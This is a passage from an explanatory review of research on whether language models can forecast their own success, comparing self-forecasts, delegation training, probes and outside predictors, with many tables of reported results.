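| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 | 55.1% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 | 42.0% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

GLM-5.2 made the best forecasts, but all three models did worse than they would have by forecasting their average success rate every time. The score for that constant forecast, in the last column, is the success rate multiplied by the failure rate. Much of the error came from overconfidence. Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from each of its forecasts lowers its Brier score by the square of that amount, which would bring the three scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, about as good as the constant forecasts. The corrected forecasts might still rank tasks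 well, because the Brier score also penalises forecasts that are too extreme.

Two tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 show how mixed the forecasts were. On one, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded in 29. On the other, both models forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

GLM-5.2 completes 62.3% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks on a single attempt, compared with 87.4% for the best systems, so these results do not show how well the best models forecast. If the Claude trend on short programming tasks holds more widely, those models should be less overconfident, but the results on long software tasks give little reason to assume this.

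### Asking about effort and ability

Asking models to rate their "confidence" may be part of the problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models attempt 38 tasks, from recalling facts to competition mathematics. After each attempt, the models rated their confidence, effort, ability and understanding from 1 to 10, along with three feelings or motives, such as how pleasant the task was.

The models' effort ratings were most often the best predictor of failure, with higher effort indicating failure. Ability ratings also did well, while confidence ratings were rarely the best predictor. On a selection of tasks, ability ratings from GPT-5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and effort ratings from a Qwen model each had an AUROC of 0.89. When read as probabilities of success, effort ratings also gave less optimistic forecasts than confidence ratings.

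For each model, the team compared its best rating with its confidence rating. The best rating's AUROC was higher by an average of 10.1 percentage points for commercial models and 8.4 for freely available ones on the standard tasks, and by 6.7 and 8.9 points on the hard tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage over confidence, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to beat confidence partly by luck. But effort also added the most when the team combined each rating with confidence in a statistical model, so the evidence for effort doesn't come from these figures alone.

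Effort ratings were most informative for tasks that require reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence did better for tasks that mostly require recall. This makes sense, since a model can fail to recall a fact regardless of how much effort it makes. Failures were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on tasks with several steps of reasoning.

The models gave all these ratings after attempting the task. To see whether ratings also help before an attempt, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave six models the hard tasks and let them decline questions. In some versions, the prompt first asked the model to reflect on its confidence, effort, ability, or all three. The table shows the percentage of attempted questions that each model answered correctly.

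| Model | Must answer | May decline | Reflects on confidence | Reflects on effort | Reflects on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

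Declining questions at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average, so a clear rise means that a model could partly predict which questions it would fail. Accuracy rose clearly for Claude, DeepSeek and GPT, even without a prompt to reflect. The advantage of effort over confidence was much smaller before the task than after it. Claude did about four points better with effort than with confidence. The differences for the other models were around a point or less, and Llama did slightly worse with effort.

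The team also scored the decisions to decline with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have failed with the share of its failures that it avoided. For Claude, F1 rose from 0.487 with confidence to 0.594 with effort. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because F1 can mislead when failures are common. Claude failed about 72% of these questions when it had to answer, so declining all of them would have scored 0.84.

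Gemini hardly ever declined a question, but its ratings before the task became more informative when it reflected on effort or ability. A model's ratings can therefore usefully indicate that it is likely to fail even when it goes on to answer, in which case the user would do better to act on the ratings herself.

### Training models to hand over what they cannot do

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system.

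To find out which choice was right, the team had the model attempt each question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded. A multiple-choice science question needed three successes, because a correct guess is more likely. Under the mathematics rule, a question that the model gets right only 20% of the time has a 67% chance of counting as solvable, so a decision to go ahead can count as correct even when a single attempt would probably fail.

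The team then compared two ways of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce the right choice for each question, sometimes with a written rationale. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own rationale, makes a choice and receives a reward of +1 for a right choice or −1 for a wrong one.

Either method can change the ability the model is supposed to judge. A model could learn to delegate by becoming worse at mathematics, which would make its forecast of failure correct. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each model after training and scored its choices against the new results.

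Models that learned only to reproduce the right choice kept, on average, about 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Those that also learned to reproduce a rationale kept 83% to 91%. With reinforcement learning, performance stayed about the same, and the set of questions each model could solve changed no more than it would by chance between repeated tests.

Reinforcement learning usually led to the best choices as well. The team scored the choices with *macro F1*, which averages separate scores for solving and delegating, so that a model can't do well by always making the more common choice. A model that can solve 82% of questions and never delegates makes the right choice 82% of the time, but its macro F1 is 0.45. Four Qwen models scored 0.49–0.53 in mathematics before training and 0.75–0.80 after reinforcement learning. In science, their scores rose from 0.42–0.46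 to 0.57–0.67, and the largest model gained the least.

When a model can either solve a question or delegate it, choosing the right number of questions to solve is much easier than choosing the right ones. One Qwen model, trained to reproduce a stronger model's rationales, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions when it could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, less than the 81.8% it would have achieved by never delegating. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

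Some of this success came from telling easy tests from hard ones. The mathematics questions came from three sources, ranging from school problems to a difficult competition. When the team shuffled a model's choices within each source, its macro F1 fell by only 3 to 10 points. The models had learned something about individual questions, but much of their score depended on the source.

The skill partly carried over to new subjects. Two Qwen models trained on science scored 0.79 and 0.78 in mathematics, almost as well as those trained on mathematics. The models trained on mathematics scored only 0.63 and 0.51 in science. On a separate set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, one model chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest.

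Before training, both models chose to attempt all 722 programming problems, although they solved only 56% and 68% on a single try. After training on mathematics or science, they still chose to attempt between 83% and 92%, but macro F1 rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6. Training therefore reduced their overconfidence in a subject it had not covered.

These choices can also save money. In a trial on mathematics questions, a small Qwen model chose which questions to pass to a much larger model. Together they got 80% right, compared with 69% for the small model alone and 86% for the large model alone. Passing on the same number of questions at random gave 72%. Yang and colleagues trained models with at most 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and the best models could respond differently to this training.

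### Whether reasoning models solve the task first

A forecast for a short task is no longer a prediction if the model has already solved the task in its hidden reasoning. A user who wants an accurate number may not mind, although the forecast then takes about as much computation as the attempt. This is a bigger problem for the claim that models can judge tasks they have not tried.

Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem on short tasks by turning reasoning off, but that could have made some models look more overconfident than they are. The prompt in the first experiment did not say the model would have to write its program without reasoning, so a model that normally reasons may have forecast how well it would do with reasoning. This can't explain all of the overconfidence, because models that never reason were overconfident too. Forecasts were also too high in the contract experiment,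 where the prompt specified an attempt "with no chain-of-thought" (no written reasoning).

Long tasks are a better test because a model cannot silently repair software it has not yet examined, or know how a computer will respond to commands it has not yet run. On the long tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than other models, and sometimes worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC. The reasoning models should have done better if reasoning led to good forecasts.

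The problem takes another form with the models that Yang and colleagues trained, which usually wrote a rationale before choosing. In one setting, the rationale and choice averaged about 151 tokens, or word fragments, which is enough to solve an easy problem. When the team had the models choose first instead, performance was similar in all three settings tested, so the models didn't need written working to choose well. But they still compute a lot before producing their first word, and for the simplest questions this might include finding the answer.

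### Forecasts for whole kinds of task

People often think about a model's abilities by subject, such as mathematics or law, so it also matters whether a model can forecast its success on a whole kind of task.

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied four models, including GPT-4o, that made predictions from tables of data in fields such as medicine and finance. Each model received a description of a data set and of what it would have to predict, then rated its skill from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1, or forecast its own AUROC. These answers were comparatively unreliable guides to how well the model did.

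The predictions themselves were more informative. Ren and colleagues could often tell whether a model suited the task by running it on examples, without knowing the right answers. One warning sign was that the model gave nearly the same prediction for every example. This method can't replace a self-forecast, because the model has to attempt the task first.

The team also found that success on one task was a poor guide to success on another from the same data set. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between data sets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUROC, and differences between tasks within them accounted for the rest. Some of the variation between tasks arises because certain outcomes are harder for anyone to predict. When the team compared the model's AUROC with that of a conventional statistical model trained on the correct answers, the share due to differences between data sets rose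 to 53%. So models do have stronger and weaker subjects, but a user who has seen a model predict one outcome well from a set of medical records can't safely assume that it will predict another well.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, used a model's confidence to predict how seven multiple-choice tests would rank by its accuracy. They defined confidence as the probability the model assigned to its preferred answer, averaged over the questions in a test. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.68 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.61 for Qwen3-4B and 0.86 for the newer Qwen3.5-4B. With only seven tests, a random ranking would reach 0.61 about 8% of the time and 0.86 about 1% of the time, so only the Qwen3.5-4B result is strong evidence.

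Ranking individual questions is a separate skill from ranking whole tests. Qwen3-4B ranked questions better than Qwen3-1.7B (AUROC 0.76 against 0.68) but ranked the seven tests slightly less well. This kind of confidence is also not a self-forecast, because the model had already processed and compared the possible answers.

Cho and colleagues also tried estimating a model's accuracy on each test from a few questions with known answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, average confidence was 33 percentage points away from accuracy, while an estimate from four questions was off by about 18. Qwen3.5-4B's confidence was only 6 points away, slightly closer than an estimate from 16 questions. A user may therefore learn more from checking a few answers than from a weak model's confidence, while a better-calibrated model could save her some of that checking.

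## The view that these forecasts rest on what any reader of the question could see

A model can forecast its success fairly well without using any information about itself. Language models generally do better on school arithmetic than on olympiad problems, and better on famous people than on obscure ones. A forecaster who knows only this can achieve an AUROC well above 0.5, even if she makes the same forecasts for every model. On the sceptical view, self-forecasts rely mostly on general patterns like these and little on privileged information about the model.

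If this view is right, a model's forecast of its own success is least reliable where the model departs from the usual pattern of difficulty, as when it can do calculus but fails at sums. A user may expect it to get a sum right because the sum looks easy. The forecast may be high for the same reason, and the user may then mistake it for independent confirmation.

A question's subject reveals a lot about whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reduced questions to their names and nouns and put these into a sentence beginning "This text discusses". They trained a classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity as it read that sentence, whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On three sets of factual questions and one of difficult mathematics, the classifier's AUROC exceeded chance (0.5) by 54% to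 76% of the margin it reached with the full questions. On a set of school word problems it fell to chance, presumably because words such as "savings account" don't indicate what calculation is needed. These results aren't a pure measure of what an outsider could see, because a model's response to a name may depend on what that model has learned.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

To test whether a model has privileged knowledge of itself, researchers usually train it and a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Both then predict how the first model will behave on new questions. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, it may be using information that isn't in the record. Researchers also need to repeat the test with the roles swapped, because a model that is better at prediction in general will do better whichever model it is predicting.

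Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Looking Inward* and found that models predicted their own replies better than another model did. They asked models about simple properties of replies they had not yet given, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8% accuracy after training on the same examples. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old (35.4% against 21.7%), although that training had included no questions about its own replies.

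Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its reply by first working out the reply internally. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The models were also no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway their own answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

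A model could predict its own answer exactly and still be unable to predict whether that answer is correct. The second character of a reply depends only on the reply, but its correctness also depends on the facts, which the model may have wrong. Binder and colleagues cite only one earlier comparison of this kind for predictions of success, by Kadavath and colleagues, which gave mixed but generally positive results for models at the level of GPT-3.

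### Qwen and Llama predict each other

Xiao and colleagues applied the test to predictions of success, using newer models. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on about 10,000 graded answers to MMLU questions, then had each predict its own success and the other's on about 3,500 more questions. In one version the predictor saw only the question, as it would for a self-forecast, and in the other it also saw the answer.

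| Model whose success is predicted | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |

The team highlights accuracy, but AUROC is more informative here. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "yes" would have done about as well. By AUROC, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. Qwen was also much better than Llama at judging Llama's finished answers, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

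Given only the question, Qwen predicted its own success better than Llama predicted Qwen's, with an AUROC 0.031 higher, but Llama predicted its own success slightly worse than Qwen predicted Llama's, with an AUROC 0.006 lower. Averaging the two differences roughly cancels Qwen's general strength and leaves an advantage of about 0.01 for models predicting their own success. The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models. These differences could easily be noise and would make almost no difference to a user, but they don't rule out a little privileged self-knowledge.

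Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without training them to predict success. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, but it predicted its own success less well (AUROC 0.794) than that of any other model. It predicted Gemma3-4b's success with an AUROC of 0.822, while Gemma3-4b reached only 0.587 when predicting its own.

Records of other models can also help predict a model's success. The team trained one predictor on the results of eight models and others on the results of a single model each. Given only the question, the shared predictor was about two percentage points more accurate, because models tend to fail on the same questions. When the predictor was also given the option the model chose, removing the model's name from the input lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. An outsider can therefore learn some of a model's particular strengths from its record, without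 access to its internal state.

### How agreement can hide self-knowledge

A model may have privileged knowledge of whether it will succeed even if another model predicts its success equally well. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this knowledge could be hidden because models so often succeed and fail on the same questions.

They gave questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded each model's internal activity at the end of the question, before it answered. They then trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict from this activity whether a model would answer correctly. A *self-probe* used the activity of the model whose success it was predicting, and an *external probe* used another model's activity on the same question.

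Across all the questions, self-probes had no reliable advantage. In mathematics, even activity from an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison and doesn't answer questions, worked as well as the model's own activity. But any two of the three question-answering models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs that one will succeed are usually signs that the other will too.

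This can produce a tie. Suppose models A and B get the same result on 80 of 100 questions and opposite results on the other 20. Predictions based on A's activity are right about A's success on 80 of the questions, and predictions based on B's activity are right about B's success on all 100.

| Source of the prediction about A | Correct on the 80 shared results | Correct on the 20 opposite results | Total |
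|---|---|---|---|
| A's own activity | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| B's activity | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The totals are equal, although each model's activity contains information about its own success that the other's lacks. Ashuach and colleagues looked for such information by testing the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because an external probe could then have learned simply to reverse its predictions.

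On factual questions, self-probes now did better than external probes in all nine combinations of three models and three data sets. The team reports an advantage of about 5%, meaning that the self-probes closed about 5% of the gap between the external probes' AUROC and a perfect score. The advantage in AUROC itself was small. When the team added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another source for external probes, the gains for the original three models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 and were no longer consistently significant on one data set.

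The self-probes were also weak in absolute terms. The reported gains and percentages imply that their AUROCs on these questions were only about 0.50 to 0.57 when averaged over layers, and about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. The models had some privileged information about whether they would recall a fact, but it barely separated successes from failures on the questions where it was needed most.

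Even this small advantage may exaggerate how useful privileged knowledge is. In the invented example, the 20 questions with opposite results were chosen because B's activity gives the wrong prediction for all of them. Some of the self-probes' lead may likewise arise because the other model's success or failure misleads the external probes. The lead would still be evidence that models carry information about their own success, but its size wouldn't show how much a user could gain from that information. The user also can't pick out these questions in advance, because she would need to know which answers were right.

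In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even where the models' results differed. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can read, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has retained. Consistent with this, the self-probes' advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones. The evidence from school word problems is more limited than the rest because any given pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 questions.

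### What models say about themselves

Probes measure internal activity that users never see, and a model's stated forecast may not draw on all of it. Moran and Whiting (2026) studied stated forecasts in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each problem, and accepted only yes or no as an answer.

On factual questions, the models' predictions largely followed one shared scale of difficulty. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they predicted failure. When two models' predictions differed, the generally more confident model almost always predicted success.

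Moran and Whiting then checked whether these differences matched differences in performance. If they did, a model that predicted it could solve a problem should have done better on it than a model that predicted it couldn't. Across pairs of models, it hardly did better, and the small link vanished once the team accounted for the models' overall success rates. A model's predictions about itself fit another model's results about as well as its own.

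Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only when the team paired a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, because the reasoning models attempted each problem before predicting whether they could solve it. The test also used only yes-or-no replies. Two models that estimated their chances of success at 60% and 90% would both answer yes, so the test could miss small amounts of self-knowledge like those Ashuach and colleagues detected.

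Training can make forecasts depend more on the model's own state. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The untrained models' stated forecasts had a correlation of 0.04 with actual accuracy, while estimates read from the trained models' internal activity had a correlation of 0.73.

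These estimates followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less similar questions they followed *output consistency*, which is how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model therefore forecast a high chance of success on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

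How consistently a model answers a question is a plausible source of privileged knowledge, because a reader can't see it in the question. A reader might still partly guess it, since models' answers tend to vary more on hard questions. Forecasts based on consistency would wrongly predict success when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, whether or not people expected it to succeed.

### Reading confidence from choices

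A model's statements about itself may echo what people have written about confidence, so *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), the full version of *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, looks at models' choices instead. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it would get right and pass the rest to the teammate.

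Ackerman compared these choices with the models' results on the same questions in an earlier test. He controlled for features that an outsider could use to judge difficulty, such as subject, length and human difficulty ratings. Where possible, he also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would answer correctly. Any remaining link between a model's choices and its earlier results might reflect self-knowledge.

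Many of the 17 models showed such a link, and it tended to be stronger in newer models, but the correlation never exceeded about 0.3, so earlier success accounted for at most about 9% of the remaining variation in choices. Ackerman found that choices correlated more strongly with *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model had spread its probability over the possible answers. That correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that models have some access to their own uncertainty, but that their uncertainty is an imperfect guide to whether they are right.

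A question's visible features often influenced choices at least as much as this internal signal. Models also responded to some of these features in the wrong direction, since nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance by the model. Several models, for instance, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

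Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. Their stated confidence mostly followed the question's visible features more closely than their choices did, and followed entropy less closely. Asking a model to predict its own success may therefore reveal less of its self-knowledge than its choices would.

These results are evidence for some self-knowledge, but a comparison with another model would be a stricter test. If a question looks hard in a way that Ackerman's controls don't capture, every model might pass it on and also get it wrong. He acknowledges that he can't be certain he removed all such features.

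His Second Chance Game tests whether models can predict their own answers. A model sees a question from the earlier test, but not the answer it gave. The prompt says that answer was wrong and tells the model to choose a different one. Many models changed their answers more often than when the prompt said only that the old answer had been lost, but even for the best models, the increase was only about half of what perfect knowledge of their old answers would allow. Models that did well in this game did not always do well in the Delegate Game, so predicting an answer and knowing whether it will be right seem to be partly separate abilities.

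### Newer tests of self-prediction

Researchers still disagree about whether models can predict their own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this ability on unexpected behaviour they found in realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

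The team tested self-prediction by showing a model one of its own conversations and asking whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what it did. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 such examples about Qwen, and separately on the same number about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. All four trained predictors matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that only read the conversation.

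*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion with the same two models. It found that models could learn to explain their own internal workings more accurately than other models could. One of the tasks was to predict whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. A model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile, or it may appear only after the model has learned its general tendencies, which would take more examples when the behaviour is as varied as in their data.

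Two other papers also suggest that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanations of its answers with explanations from a different family of models that had given the same answers. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do in related cases. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave, though this ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks.

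These positive results concern what a model will do and why. They are compatible with the weak results on success, because a model can predict and explain its behaviour without being able to predict whether its answer is true. The evidence on self-forecasts supports a moderate version of the sceptical view. Most of their accuracy could come from the question and the record of similar models, with a small contribution from self-knowledge that is clearest for factual recall.

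### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

If a model's forecast of its own success depends mostly on the question, it rests on largely the same evidence as a user's forecast. Ackerman's results suggest that models and users may also judge that evidence in similar ways. Models' choices partly followed visible features of the question and the models' own estimates of how many educated people would answer correctly. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, people's expectations of ChatGPT similarly followed how hard tasks were for humans. Both forecasts could be too high when a question is easy for people but hard for a model.

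But the same evidence can support different forecasts, so a self-forecast that contains no privileged knowledge could still tell a user something she doesn't know. In that study, difficulty for people barely predicted where ChatGPT failed, and a forecaster with a record of language models' results could have allowed for this. The outside models in the tests by Xiao and colleagues had learned from thousands of graded answers, which few users have done.

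Models can also misread a question in ways that people don't. For example, a model may tend to pass numerical questions on even though it is good at them, and someone who knows it is good at them would not share that tendency. Most research can't show how often models and people make the same mistakes because, as *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out, researchers mainly judge a model's confidence by whether it predicts that model's own success.

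Some shared mistakes would occur by chance. If people were far too optimistic about 20% of questions and a model about 30%, both would be far too optimistic about 6% of questions if their errors were unrelated. A larger overlap would suggest that both relied on the same misleading features. A smaller one would mean that the model tended to avoid this mistake on questions where people made it.

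## The view that models should succeed where people expect them to

Asking a model to forecast its own success won't always protect users if its forecasts share some of their mistakes. Developers could instead try to build models that succeed where people expect them to. Vafa and colleagues propose that the best model is the one whose successes people can infer most reliably from a few interactions. A developer who accepts this should judge a model on the questions people would choose to give it, given what they have seen it do.

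### How a better model can do worse

One model *dominates* another if it correctly answers every question the other does. The dominant model scores at least as well on any fixed set of questions. But it can score worse when people choose the questions, because they may choose different ones for each model.

The proof by Vafa and colleagues uses only two questions. Suppose the dominant model fails at least one question and the weaker model answers at least one correctly. If people give the dominant model only the question it fails, and the weaker model only the one it gets right, the models score 0% and 100%. This holds however large the gap in ability is, but the proof puts no limit on how badly people choose questions. It shows that the weaker model can score higher, but not how often this happens.

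In the team's more realistic example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that Model A is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that Model B can do all three. The table assumes 100 questions of each kind.

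| Model | Questions the user hands over | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

Model B is less accurate in use, but it gives twice as many right answers. If a right answer gains the user 1 point and a wrong one loses her *c* points, Model A scores 100 points and Model B scores 200 − 100*c*. She is worse off with Model B only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

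### Scoring eight models

Vafa and colleagues account for this in a measure called *weighted generalized accuracy*. If a person's expectation for a question is *b*, the score is *b* when the model answers correctly and α(1 − *b*) when it doesn't, where α is the weight on wrong answers. An expectation of 0.9 scores 0.9 if the model is right and 0.1α if it is wrong. They average these scores and divide by the average that perfect expectations would score, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

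Each α corresponds to a deployment threshold. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses α, using the model is worthwhile on average when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1, 90% when α is 9 and 99% when α is 99.

The team scored eight models from around 2023 on 500 random pairs of questions. They used BERT, trained on the survey, to help estimate what a person would expect of a model on one question after seeing its answer to the other.

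| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| StripedHyena Nous 7B | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

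GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% and 90% thresholds and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

The scores are weak evidence for this. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. Scores at that threshold depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and roughly equal one minus the average expectation of success on those questions. The estimated expectations for wrong answers therefore averaged a little over 60% for all eight models. A user who required 99% confidence wouldn't give a model a question they were only 60% confident it would answer correctly.

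The ranking at 50% may mostly reflect how accurate the models were. If someone expected every model to have a 60% chance of success on every question, a model that is right 35% of the time would score 0.47, and one that is right 85% of the time would score 0.57. The reported scores cover almost exactly this range.

Drawing the pairs at random may also have caused the reversal. The two questions in a random pair usually have little to do with each other, so a right answer to the first is poor evidence about the second. But a more accurate model gets more first questions right, which raises people's expectations for the second question, even when the model then gets it wrong. Such a model could come last at 99% even if its mistakes were no stranger than any other model's. Real users probably test a model on something closer to the task they have in mind.

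The threshold at which the reversal happens also depends on the measure. GPT-4's weighted accuracy (0.386) was already below Alpaca's (0.393) at a 95% threshold. With cross-entropy, another way to score probabilities, GPT-4 was still the best model at 95% and came last only at 99%.

Individual cases from the survey are more persuasive. In one, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out which position a soccer player held after a series of swaps. People who saw this grew more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem about another player, but it got that problem wrong.

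### When an update hurts its users

In an older experiment with real people, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found a related reversal. Online workers played a game in which an AI system called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also give up the reward and have the label computed correctly. Marvin's overall accuracy was 80%, and accepting a label made money on average only when it was more than 80% likely to be right, so workers had to learn where Marvin failed, such as on blue squares.

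Halfway through the 150 rounds, the team raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if its remaining errors were all on objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. If it began to fail on objects it used to get right, they did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to relearn where it failed.

The helpful update is an example of dominance, since the new Marvin was right wherever the old one had been. The update did no harm while workers' existing expectations still held. In the calculus example, a user is harmed by inferring too much from a new ability. This is plausible because people tend to generalise between related tasks, but neither study tested whether people do worse with a language model that dominates another than with the one it dominates.

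### Changing what people expect

Another approach is to change people's expectations instead of the model. Dreyfuss and Raux consider both approaches. They tested whether presenting AI systems in a less human-like way would make people less likely to assume that the systems struggle where humans do.

Participants chose between a human and an AI system to solve two sets of mathematics problems. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each. Participants first made 60 practice choices and saw the result of each one. They then decided who should solve ten problems from each set. Choosing humans for the grade-school problems and AI for the high-school ones was best and would give 14.4 correct answers on average. Using AI for both would give 13.2, and using humans for both would give 10.1.

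In theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI will never settle on the best choice. Once she believes that AI is better than people at one set of tasks, she infers that it has more ability and must be better at the other set too, so she ends up using it for everything or for nothing. If she uses it for nothing, she never sees the results that would correct her.

Fifty-nine participants saw the AI system presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 saw a "black box", described without reference to a human. In the Morgan group, 34% chose AI for both sets, compared with 15% in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

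These percentages are based on few people, since only about 20 in one group and 9 in the other chose AI for everything. In an earlier sample of 309, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but participants made the best choice no more often, so some must have switched to another poor option. Dreyfuss and Raux think many had misjudged how hard the two sets were for humans, and in the second sample they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

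The difference in over-adoption remained about 20 percentage points after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for initial expectations. This control matters because the black box also lowered expectations of AI in general, which could by itself explain why fewer people used it for everything. By the end, black-box participants' expectations for one set were unrelated to their expectations for the other, as they should be if people had stopped thinking the system had one general ability.

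Developers could also tell users directly where a model is strong and weak. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes publishing profiles that compare a model with people on a range of tasks, measured in standard deviations of human scores. In an illustration with two tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was above average in both, by 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 in puzzles.

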